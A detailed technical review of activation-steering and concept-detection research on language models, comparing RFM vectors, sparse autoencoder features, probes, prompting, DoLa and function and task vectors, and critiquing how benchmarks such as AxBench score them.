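The other large improvement came from changing the labels. The original method gives every prompt with the prefix a label of 1, although the prefix may have little effect on some of them. A prefix about a fear of snakes, for example, is hardly relevant to a question about the colour of the sky. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the chosen token's total attention to the prefix, a number between 0 and 1. Prompts without the prefix kept their label of 0.

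These soft labels raised the RFM's score from 78.2% to 94.8%. Linear regression improved more, from 50.8% to 83.5%, which is higher than the RFM's score with ordinary labels. The standard difference-in-means method cannot use soft labels because it needs two separate groups.

The researchers also developed a way to choose which layers to steer. At each layer, they compared the chosen token's attention to the prefix with its attention after they shuffled the attention weights among the earlier tokens. They shuffled the weights 500 times for each prompt and attention head (one of several attention mechanisms that work in parallel within a layer). A layer ranks highly if the real attention to the prefix is often significantly greater than the shuffled attention.

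On a random sample of 25 concepts, steering the highest-ranked layers worked much better than steering the same number of lowest-ranked ones. But in the 8-billion-parameter model, steering all layers worked best. The improvement from 49.3% to 94.8% therefore came from the tokens and labels.

The small model's result did not carry over fully to larger models. Soft labels lowered the score from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama 3.1 70B but raised it from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama 3.3 70B. With three times as much training data, soft labels outperformed ordinary labels in both models, but the scores of 84.3% and 85.9% were still about 10 points below the small model's. The hardest class was fears in Llama 3.1 70B, at 66.9%, and experts in Llama 3.3 70B, at 77.5%.

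This re-test is a follow-up by Radhakrishnan, one of the two lead authors of the Science article. That makes the low score for the original settings more credible in one respect, because the researchers had the same training data and knew the method well. But a weak baseline also makes a new method look better.

### What counts as a steered concept

The percentages that Davarmanesh and colleagues report are average scores, although they describe them as shares of concepts steered. The steered model answers five questions for each class of concepts, each in 20 words or fewer. One question for the love-of-a-place class is which skill the model would most like to master instantly. When the researchers steered towards Copenhagen with a vector from the line break, the model chose the lyre. With the attention rule, it chose fluent Danish. Another language model, GPT-4o, scores each answer 1 if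 it fits the concept and 0 if not, and a concept's score is the average over the five questions.

An average of 49.3% could mean that steering succeeds on every question for about half of the concepts, or on about half of the questions for every concept. Counting the concepts that can be steered requires a threshold, such as success on at least four of the five questions. A concept below that threshold scores at most 0.6, and one that meets it scores at least 0.8. The class averages therefore imply that between 21% and 57% of concepts met the threshold with the original token and at least 87% did with the full method, so the improvement was large by this measure too.

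These figures still depend on the benchmark's generous scoring rule. The researchers steer the model at several strengths and count a question as a success if any of the resulting answers succeeds. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used six strengths with ordinary labels and ten with soft labels. They chose the range so that the lowest strength changed the answer and the highest produced incomplete or incoherent text.

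Here is an invented example with three strengths:

| Question | Strength 0.6 | Strength 0.7 | Strength 0.8 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

This concept would score 0.8 on the benchmark, although no single steering strength works on more than two of the five questions. Someone who had to set the strength before seeing the answers could expect at most 0.4.

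The rule also makes success by luck more likely. If an answer had a 20% chance of success at each strength, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74% with six strengths and 89% with ten. Answers at neighbouring strengths are often similar, so the actual effect is probably smaller. Mistakes by the judge would accumulate in the same way, but they seem to be rare in at least some classes, since only 6.7% of the questions about places counted as successes after six attempts with the "assistant" token.

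Soft labels were tried at more strengths, so scoring the best of several attempts could have given them some of their advantage. Davarmanesh and colleagues checked this by testing ordinary labels at the same ten strengths. The average stayed at 78%, so the extra attempts do not explain the improvement. The score for love of a place fell from 78% to 73%. Adding strengths cannot lower a best-of-several score if the answers at the original strengths and their judgements stay the same, so this drop probably reflects variation between runs. Differences of a few points in these tables are hard to interpret without confidence intervals.

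Taking the best strength is a reasonable way to test whether a vector can ever evoke a concept, but it does not measure how often the vector will work for a user, who needs one strength that works on new prompts.

### Choosing the strength on separate data

A fairer test would choose the strength on one set of questions and measure success on another. With the same answers and judgements, the result could not be higher than under the best-of-several rule. The size of any drop would depend on how much the best strength varies between questions.

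Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, used such a design on 11 other tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and positive sentiment. Radhakrishnan and Belkin, two more authors of the Science article, also took part. The researchers chose one strength per task on a small set of prompts and then tested it on 50 new ones. These are the average scores:

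| Direction and strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, fixed | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Difference in means, fixed | 46.8% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 74.6% |
| Logistic regression, fixed | 55.1% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Random, fixed | 22.9% | 32.0% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| RFM, varying | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Random, varying | 46.5% | 72.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

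At a fixed strength, RFM directions were far better than random ones but no better overall than those from simpler methods. The tasks differ from the 512 concepts, so we can't tell from these scores how far the 94.8% would fall. But the scores suggest that RFM's small lead on the benchmark may not carry over to other tasks.

In the rows marked "varying", the strength is a linear function of the current activation, α = c·h + b. The researchers learned c and b for each layer from ten examples of the desired output per task. A fixed strength may be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Varying it addresses this problem, and raised the RFM's average by 8 to 21 points. But some of the improvement may not come from a better choice of strength. In Qwen, a random direction with a varying strength did better than the RFM direction with a fixed one, so the learned function must itself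 contribute much of the steering.

Detectors have a similar problem when researchers choose the threshold on the test data. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) measured how much this inflated the results of RFM detectors. Accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on average and by 3.8 at most. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, rose by 2.1 points on average but by 25.2 in the worst case. That study applied a single threshold to all 500 test sentences, whereas the steering benchmark uses a separately chosen strength for every answer, which leaves much more room for inflated scores.

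### Tests by other teams

Two teams with no authors in common with the Science article have tested RFMs, although neither used the 512 concepts. In *ExpertSteer*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained RFMs on the activations of specialised models, such as a medical one, and used the resulting vectors to steer general models. They chose the steering strength and the number of layers using separate development data. RFM vectors did better than vectors from the difference in means or principal components on all four benchmarks with both models tested. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53.6% correctly with the RFM vector, 42.6% with either alternative and 45.6% without steering.

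This is independent evidence that RFMs can find useful directions, but the researchers had built their own method around the algorithm, so they had a reason to want it to win. The benefit was also much smaller when the vector came from Llama itself, as in the Science article. Llama's accuracy on MMLU medical questions then rose only from 61.0% to 63.0%.

Hazenoot and colleagues tested detection instead of steering, using RFMs and linear probes to find sentences about environmental, social and governance topics in company reports and news articles. When both methods used the same training and test sentences, the linear probe was more accurate in all 12 combinations of topic and model, by 4.3 points on average, although the researchers had expected the RFM vectors to do best. Five of the 12 differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

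The comparison somewhat favoured the probe because it learned how much weight to give each layer, while the RFM score was an unweighted average over layers. Beaglehole and colleagues had trained a second predictor to combine the layers, so the result does not refute their claims about detection. The RFM vectors were also more sensitive to the wording around each sentence. Across seven wordings for the governance topic, their accuracy varied by 7 to 9 points, compared with 3 to 5 points for a probe on the last token.

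## How do the methods compare when tested on the same 500 concepts?

Methods are hard to rank when each paper uses its own concepts and scoring. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares a dozen methods on one benchmark with 500 concepts, a detection test and a steering test. According to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Researchers still disagree about whether the comparison was fair.

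### Where the concepts and examples come from

All the concepts are labels of SAE features. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public set for Google's Gemma 2 models, and the labels come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes a short label for each feature. Language models wrote most of these labels. The tests cover the chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. Each layer has its own SAE and its own list of 500 concepts, and all methods are tested on the same list at a given layer.

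About two thirds of the concepts concern ordinary text, and the rest concern code or mathematics. Typical examples are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "layout attributes in a UI design context". These concepts have little in common with the fears, places and personas in the Science article, so a method could do well on one set and badly on the other.

The examples for each concept are of three kinds:

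- A positive is an answer to an ordinary instruction in which GPT-4o mini includes the concept.
- An ordinary negative is Gemma's own answer to an instruction that does not ask for the concept.
- A hard negative contains a word related to the concept, but GPT-4o mini uses the word in an unrelated sense.

Each concept has 72 positives and 72 ordinary negatives for training. Hard negatives appear only in the detection test.

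### The two tests

In the detection test, a method scores each token, and the highest token score is the text's score, though elsewhere the paper describes this step as taking the mean. The researchers then compute the AUROC for each concept and average it over all concepts.

The steering test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of requests to chat models. The steered model answers each one at 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini gives every answer a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

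S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Jørgensen and Hansen give some examples from their own use of the test. When they steered Gemma towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French, it answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The ratings were C = 2, I = 2 and F = 1:

S = 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

When steered towards China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. The ratings were C = 2, I = 0 and F = 1. The formula divides by I, so it is undefined when I = 0, but the score approaches zero as I does. With I = 0.01, it would be 3 / (0.5 + 100 + 1) ≈ 0.03. The benchmark therefore scores this answer 0, although the ordinary average of the three ratings is 1.

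Five of the ten instructions determine the best strength for each concept and method, and the other five determine the score. This is stricter than the best-of-several rule for the 512 concepts, which allows a different strength for every question.

### Results for Gemma 2

The table gives averages over the two layers of each model for steering, and over all four layers for detection. LoRA and LoReFT are two light forms of fine-tuning.

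| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | — | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | — | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
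| Principal components | 0.652 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | — | — |

For steering, GPT-4o mini wrote prompts telling Gemma to include each concept, even where it seemed out of place. These prompts worked better than any method that changed the activations, and the gap was much larger in the 9-billion-parameter model. For detection, the difference in means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did best, with no significant difference between them.

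The averages also limit how many concepts each method could have steered well. An answer scores 0 if any of its ratings is zero, and otherwise 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The labelled SAE features averaged 0.165 over all four layers, so between 8% and 17% of their answers scored above zero. For the difference in means (0.239), the range is 12% to 24%, and for prompting (0.894), it is 45% to 89%.

If a concept counts as covered when its five test answers average at least 1, then by the same reasoning SAE features covered at most 17% of concepts and the difference in means at most 24%. With coverage this low, neither method of making steering vectors is concept-agnostic in any useful sense, at least as Wu and colleagues implemented it.

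The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst steering methods, much like the logistic regression in Zou and colleagues' experiment on utility. For the SAEs, using the training examples to choose a feature, instead of relying on its label, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Poor labels therefore explain most of the SAEs' weakness in detection, but a feature that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model toward it.

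LAT, the reading method from 2023, also did poorly. But Wu and colleagues paired activations at random and left out the prompts that Zou and colleagues had used to bring out a concept, so they tested only part of the original procedure.

### A confounder in the detection test

GPT-4o mini wrote all the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, in the test data as well as the training data. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the writer instead of the concept. Most concepts have 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and about five hard negatives in the test. A detector that only recognised the writer would rank every positive above the ordinary negatives and do no better than chance on the hard ones, which GPT-4o mini also wrote. Its AUROC would be about

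(36 + 5 × 0.5) / 41 ≈ 0.94

That is as high as the best scores in the table. It does not prove that any method worked this way, but the high averages alone cannot rule it out. The result for word counts, which need no access to the activations, also suggests that many of the positives are easy to recognise.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, provide some evidence that the difference in means detects concepts. They had a language model agent write pairs of sentences, one with a concept and one without, then took the difference in means and tested it on ten AxBench concepts in the 9-billion-parameter model. Because the same agent wrote both sentences in each pair, the direction could not rely on differences between writers. Its AUROC was 0.892 on the full test and 0.856 on the hard negatives alone, compared with 0.704 and 0.693 for the labelled SAE features.

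The hard negatives had a larger effect on a third method, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Its AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.756. Ten concepts are too few to rank the methods precisely, and the researchers were testing their own method. But their result for SAE features is close to the 0.659 that Wu and colleagues found at the same layer.

### ReFT-r1, the method that came with the benchmark

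Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1). It learns one vector w for both detection and steering. The detection score of a token with activation h is

a = ReLU(h·w)

During training, the method adds w to every token's activation, multiplied by the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. It then adjusts w to make the positive examples more likely, while penalizing detection scores outside the top k. This trains w both to pick out a few relevant tokens and to make the model write about the concept. After training, w steers like any other vector.

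ReFT-r1 was the only steering-vector method that came close to fine-tuning. It has an advantage over the difference in means because it is trained directly to produce the kind of text that scores well on the steering test. The researchers also had an interest in its success. They tuned the methods on ten concepts that overlap with the test list, although ten out of 500 cannot have raised an average by much. A larger problem is that they chose the settings by detection performance, so methods that needed different settings for steering may have scored lower than they could have.

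### Objections to the comparison

Using SAE labels as concepts could bias the results for or against SAEs. It helps SAEs because every concept comes with a feature that supposedly represents it. But it hurts them if the label is wrong or too shallow. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract patterns, and they attribute SAEs' poor results at least partly to this.

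The smaller model's SAEs were also trained on its base version, because none existed for the chat version. This probably made little difference to steering, since SAEs did no better in the 9-billion-parameter model, where they were trained on the chat version.

The AxBench paper describes choosing a separate steering strength for every concept and method, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's objection that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all features. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested new methods on the benchmark, also describes a separate choice for each vector. A weaker version of the objection is still reasonable, because choosing among 14 strengths from five answers each is unreliable when most answers score 0, and prompting does not require this choice.

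Another complaint is that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters little to someone who wants to control a chat model, since they can use a prompt too. It matters more when testing whether a concept has a usable direction in the model's activations, where comparing SAEs with the difference in means is more informative than comparing either with prompting.

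The judge, GPT-4o mini, is the same language model that wrote the positive examples and the steering prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it made several clear mistakes in their own run. When they steered Gemma towards cavalry, Gemma turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse, and the judge gave 0 for the concept. When they steered it towards Spain, it wrote a code comment in Spanish and again got 0. In a small trial, Danish bachelor's students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some scales, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

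### Choosing SAE features that affect the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave the first detailed defence of SAEs in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argued that some features mainly respond to the input while others mainly influence the output, and that people usually choose features by the texts that activate them. Their "output score" directly measures a feature's influence on the output. They find the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most, amplify the feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of these tokens becomes.

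Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score in the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. In the original study, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31.

But when the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the test. The filtered average covers an easier list of concepts, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and the other methods cover all 500. In a separate random sample of features from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60%. Bao and colleagues list 0.546 simply as the score for SAEs, next to scores for the full list.

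Even without the filter, Arad and colleagues' scores were well above the 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. They used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and different instructions. They also averaged each rating over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is rated (2, 0, 2) and another (0, 2, 2). Under the original rule both score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

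### The partial rebuttal of May 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They ran their procedure on 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to physics. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature fired, and counted the feature as detecting a tag if this share passed a threshold. They then rated every combination of feature and tag with a modified F1 score:

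F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and π is the share of posts with the tag. The weight w makes scores for common and rare tags comparable by treating every tag as if it occurred in a share π₀ of posts. The researchers set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is then about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. This favours features that rarely fire on posts without the tag, even if they miss many posts that have it.

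Next, they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score, and kept the best 50 remaining pairs. They tested each pair at 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation so that they never chose a strength and measured its success on the same answers. They also left one of the two layers and four of the forums out of all tuning, which makes it less likely that the procedure works only on the layer and forums used to tune it.

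For several forums, the selected SAE features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in the original study. They did not match prompting, which also improved with the simpler tags, but they came close on the rating for the concept alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen independently replicated one part of the original result. When they drew 100 features at random and used the features' Neuronpedia labels, the steering scores were again low and largely agreed with those of Wu and colleagues. The low average for ordinary labelled features is therefore probably not an accident of the first experiment.

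The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original study, which measured it on other concepts and layers, and did not train LoRA on the new tags. Since prompting improved with these tags, LoRA might have improved too. The comparison with the difference in means has the same problem, although the labelled posts would have been enough to compute a steering vector for each tag. Only a comparison with those vectors could show whether the SAE contributed anything beyond the labels.

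Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the procedure must have found features that are easier to steer with. The output score contributed little to finding them.

The selection also limits how far the result generalizes. Each SAE has about 131,000 features, and 50 pairs involve at most 0.04% of them. The study shows that some features steer well and that people can find them with labelled data, but not that any given concept can be steered, because the researchers used the data to choose which tags to test. To measure concept coverage, they would have needed to fix a list of tags in advance and count every tag without a good feature as a failure.

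Wu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the rebuttal. A randomly chosen feature with an automatic label usually steers badly, while the best features with human labels steer fairly well. The original study is more relevant to someone who needs a vector for a particular concept, although even its list contains only concepts that have a labelled feature.

### Later results that changed the ranking

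The rankings of the other methods have changed more than that of SAEs. The trained steering vector, which learns to make the positive examples more likely, came last for steering in the original study, where Wu and colleagues trained it at a fixed strength of 1. Later researchers varied the strength during training and got much higher scores, which Bao and colleagues list. The low original score was mostly due to a poor choice of training procedure.

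Bao and colleagues then trained the vector's strength together with its direction, so that nobody had to choose the strength afterwards. They added the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, not to the model's answer. They trained on pairs of answers with and without the concept.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the success of prompting. They measured how a steering prompt changes the activations and found that it affects some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. Their method imitates this at every layer with

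h′ = h + α·ReLU(h·w + b)·z

where z is the steering vector, and w and b determine how strongly it applies to each token. Training makes the steered activations as similar as possible to those that a prompt produces. They also list results for HyperSteer, which trains a separate network to generate an intervention from a written instruction.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 |
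|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength in training | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Trained vector, varying strength in training | 0.663 | — | 0.788 |
| Bao and colleagues | 0.803 | — | 0.905 |
| HyperSteer | — | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | — | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting is no longer clearly ahead. In the smaller model, HyperSteer beat it by only 0.01, Bao and colleagues' method by about 0.1, and Heyman and Vandeputte's by 0.14, although the answers from Heyman and Vandeputte's method were less relevant to the instruction. In the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte's lead is only 0.045. They compared a new run with the original prompting score, and the judge's ratings vary from run to run, so this result is closer to a tie. Bao and colleagues' method also scored 1.102 in Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with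 1.060 for prompting, but on only 100 concepts.

These results show that the original conclusion about steering vectors was too pessimistic. With suitable training, changing a model's activations can bring many varied concepts into its answers about as well as a prompt can. Most of these methods still need dozens of examples and a separate round of training for each concept, whereas a prompt needs only a description.

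Some later papers use AxBench's scoring without its full list of concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi report steering scores of 0.20 for their method and 0.02 for SAE features, but they used ten concepts and GPT-5 mini as the judge. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) applies the scoring to the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning tasks from remembering to creating. Its method scored 0.950 on the level "Understand", compared with 0.752 for contrastive activation addition. These scores measure the quality of steered text, but six targets provide little evidence of generality across concepts.

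## Do steering results carry over to other language models?

AxBench covers only Gemma 2, and contrastive activation addition was first tested on two sizes of Llama 2. A method that works on so few models may depend on how those models process text. Tan and colleagues found that datasets that produced effective steering in one model usually did so in a second, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence about others.

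In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva and colleagues ran a much wider test of three methods called DoLa, function vectors and task vectors. They tested DoLa on 10 models and the other two on up to 36, from 14 families and with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the researchers had worked on the original papers, so this is an independent extension.

### How DoLa contrasts layers

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) is meant to make a model's answers more factual. It uses activations from an earlier layer to adjust the model's predictions, without adding anything to the activations. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) reasoned that factual knowledge mostly enters the predictions in later layers, so a token that gains probability in those layers is more likely to be correct.

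The method has four steps for every new token:

1. DoLa computes next-token probabilities from earlier layers as well as from the last one, a technique that researchers call the logit lens.
2. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer.
3. Each token x gets the score F(x) = log(q_last(x) / q_early(x)), where q_last and q_early are its probabilities at the two layers. DoLa excludes tokens that are very unlikely at the last layer.
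4. A function called softmax turns the scores back into probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose a model has to name the capital of Washington State, and Seattle has a probability of 0.5 at both layers while Olympia rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding would choose Seattle. The DoLa scores are log(0.5/0.5) = 0 for Seattle and log(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39 for Olympia. If no other token passes the cut-off, softmax gives Seattle 0.2 and Olympia 0.8, so the model answers correctly.

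According to its abstract, DoLa "consistently improves the truthfulness" of models. In four sizes of the original Llama, it raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points. The largest gain, in the 33-billion-parameter model, came from more informative answers, because the model answered "I have no comment" 8% of the time instead of 38%. Its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

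### The missing softmax

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model scores given answers instead of writing its own. An answer's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the score. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to the true answers.

For this test only, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax in step 4 and added up the raw scores F. A raw score is positive whenever the last layer gives a token more probability than the earlier layer does. Da Silva and colleagues found that the scores were positive, so longer answers got higher totals. In several questions the true answer was also the longest, and DoLa was marked correct for choosing it.

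In the 7-billion-parameter Llama, MC2 was 0.41 without DoLa and 0.64 with DoLa as originally reported. With the softmax included, DoLa's MC2 was 0.52, so about half of the reported gain came from omitting the softmax. Chuang and colleagues reported the same 0.52 in an appendix and explained that they omitted the softmax because the results were better without it, but their main results table shows only the higher number.

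Da Silva and colleagues also tested how much a preference for long answers could raise MC2 without DoLa. They took the ordinary model's raw scores, shifted them to make them all positive, added 20 to each and summed them without a softmax. MC2 rose to 0.615, almost the same as the 0.618 they got for DoLa without the softmax. They chose 20 because it gave the largest improvement, so the result shows how much a length bias can raise MC2 but does not measure the bias in the original experiment.

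The omission would also have made DoLa seem far more general than it is. Without the softmax, MC2 rose in eight of the ten models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, it rose from 0.49 to 0.63, but it did not change when calculated correctly.

### DoLa on ten models

The table gives the results with the softmax. FACTOR tests whether the model can pick the true continuation of a news passage.

| Model | MC2, ordinary | MC2, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
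|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

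Only Llama 1, the family on which Chuang and colleagues had developed the method, clearly improved on both tests. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got slightly worse on FACTOR, and most of the other models hardly changed.

Da Silva and colleagues chose DoLa's settings on the test questions themselves, which gave DoLa an advantage in the comparison. But they chose them using a different TruthfulQA measure, which partly explains the large drop in Qwen 2 72B. With the original cut-off for unlikely tokens, that model's MC2 with DoLa was 0.60, still lower than without it. The loss for Qwen 2 7B is less certain, because an appendix table lists a lower MC2 without DoLa (0.49), which would make it a small gain.

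Da Silva and colleagues did not re-test the gain of 12 to 17 points in written answers, because the judge for that test is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI no longer offers. Chuang and colleagues had also tried MPT-7B and the much smaller GPT-2 Medium, although Da Silva and colleagues describe the original evidence as coming only from Llama 1. The share of truthful and informative answers rose from 27% to 46% on MPT-7B, but accuracy on FACTOR fell from 41% to 22% on GPT-2 Medium. Chuang and colleagues suggested that the layers of a small model differ too little for contrasting them to help.

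That explanation can't account for the failures in models with 70 billion parameters. When Da Silva and colleagues applied the logit lens to TruthfulQA, the probabilities of true and false answers were both low in the earlier layers and rose sharply at the same layer. Subtracting an early layer therefore reveals little about which answer is true.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods build on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model can infer that the task is to produce opposites. Both methods are meant to compress the examples into a single vector, so that the model can do the task without examples in the prompt.

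Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that pass on information about the task. They built a function vector as follows:

1. For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over many prompts with examples of the task. Call this average ā.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that these no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with ā and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
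3. They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and kept the heads with the largest averages.
4. They added up ā for the selected heads.

The sum is the function vector v. They added v to the last token's activation at one layer, as in ordinary steering.

The vectors were built from 10 of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. On six tasks, such as giving opposites and naming capital cities, adding the vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples. On 34 more tasks, accuracy with the vectors was 46% in GPT-J and 74% in Llama 2 70B.

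The vectors also worked on prompts unlike those used to build them. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', the vector for opposites raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%. The paper tested whether function vectors are "a general mechanism spanning many types of functions". Its evidence covers many tasks but only five models, three of which are Llama 2 models of different sizes.

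*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) extracts task vectors without searching for attention heads. The researcher runs a prompt with examples, copies the last token's activation at one layer, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a prompt without examples. The first prompt ends with a different question from the second, so the copied activation can't simply contain the answer.

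A function vector thus changes the activation h to h + v, whereas a task vector replaces h with v.

A task vector raised Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming the next letter of the alphabet from 15% to 96%, compared with 76% when the model was given ordinary examples. For the previous letter, the task vector raised accuracy from 0% to 24%, compared with 42% with examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism behind such results as still "poorly understood".

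### How often a vector can replace the examples

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from English for four other languages. For each model and task, they divided the best accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. This is close to the standard in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which counts a task vector as successful if it does about as well as the examples and better than a prompt without them.

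| Share of model-task combinations that reach: | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

For instance, if a model translates 80% of words correctly with five examples, it has to reach 72% with the vector to count in the 90% column. Function vectors met this standard in 20% of combinations at default settings and in 52% after the search. Task vectors met it in 35%.

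All of these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried every layer and kept the best result on the test words. For function vectors, they also tried eight choices for the number of heads and eight steering strengths, or 64 combinations per layer, with only 50 test words per task. With so many attempts, some good results are likely to be partly luck.

The 20% figure may, however, understate how well the original recipe works. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, the default settings used either 2 or 16 heads, but Todd and colleagues had used 20 in Llama 2 7B and 50 in Llama 2 13B. The share for the original settings is probably between 20% and 52%.

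The 90% standard is also stricter than anything Todd and colleagues claimed. Their own GPT-J vectors averaged 57.5% on questions the model could answer with examples, which would fall well short. The first column of the table gives stronger evidence against generality. Even after the search, function vectors failed to recover half of the five-shot accuracy in 24% of combinations, and task vectors failed in 31%.

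### Do a few heads carry the task?

Function vectors rely on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the information about a task. Da Silva and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-J. A vector built from only 2 of its 448 heads came close to the best result on capital cities, and the same few heads mattered across tasks.

In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the function vector had no real effect on the same task until it included 128 of the 1,024 heads, and accuracy kept improving up to 512. In Llama 3.1 8B, the heads that mattered varied from task to task, so a method that ranks heads by their average effect over all tasks can give a low rank to a head that is essential for one task.

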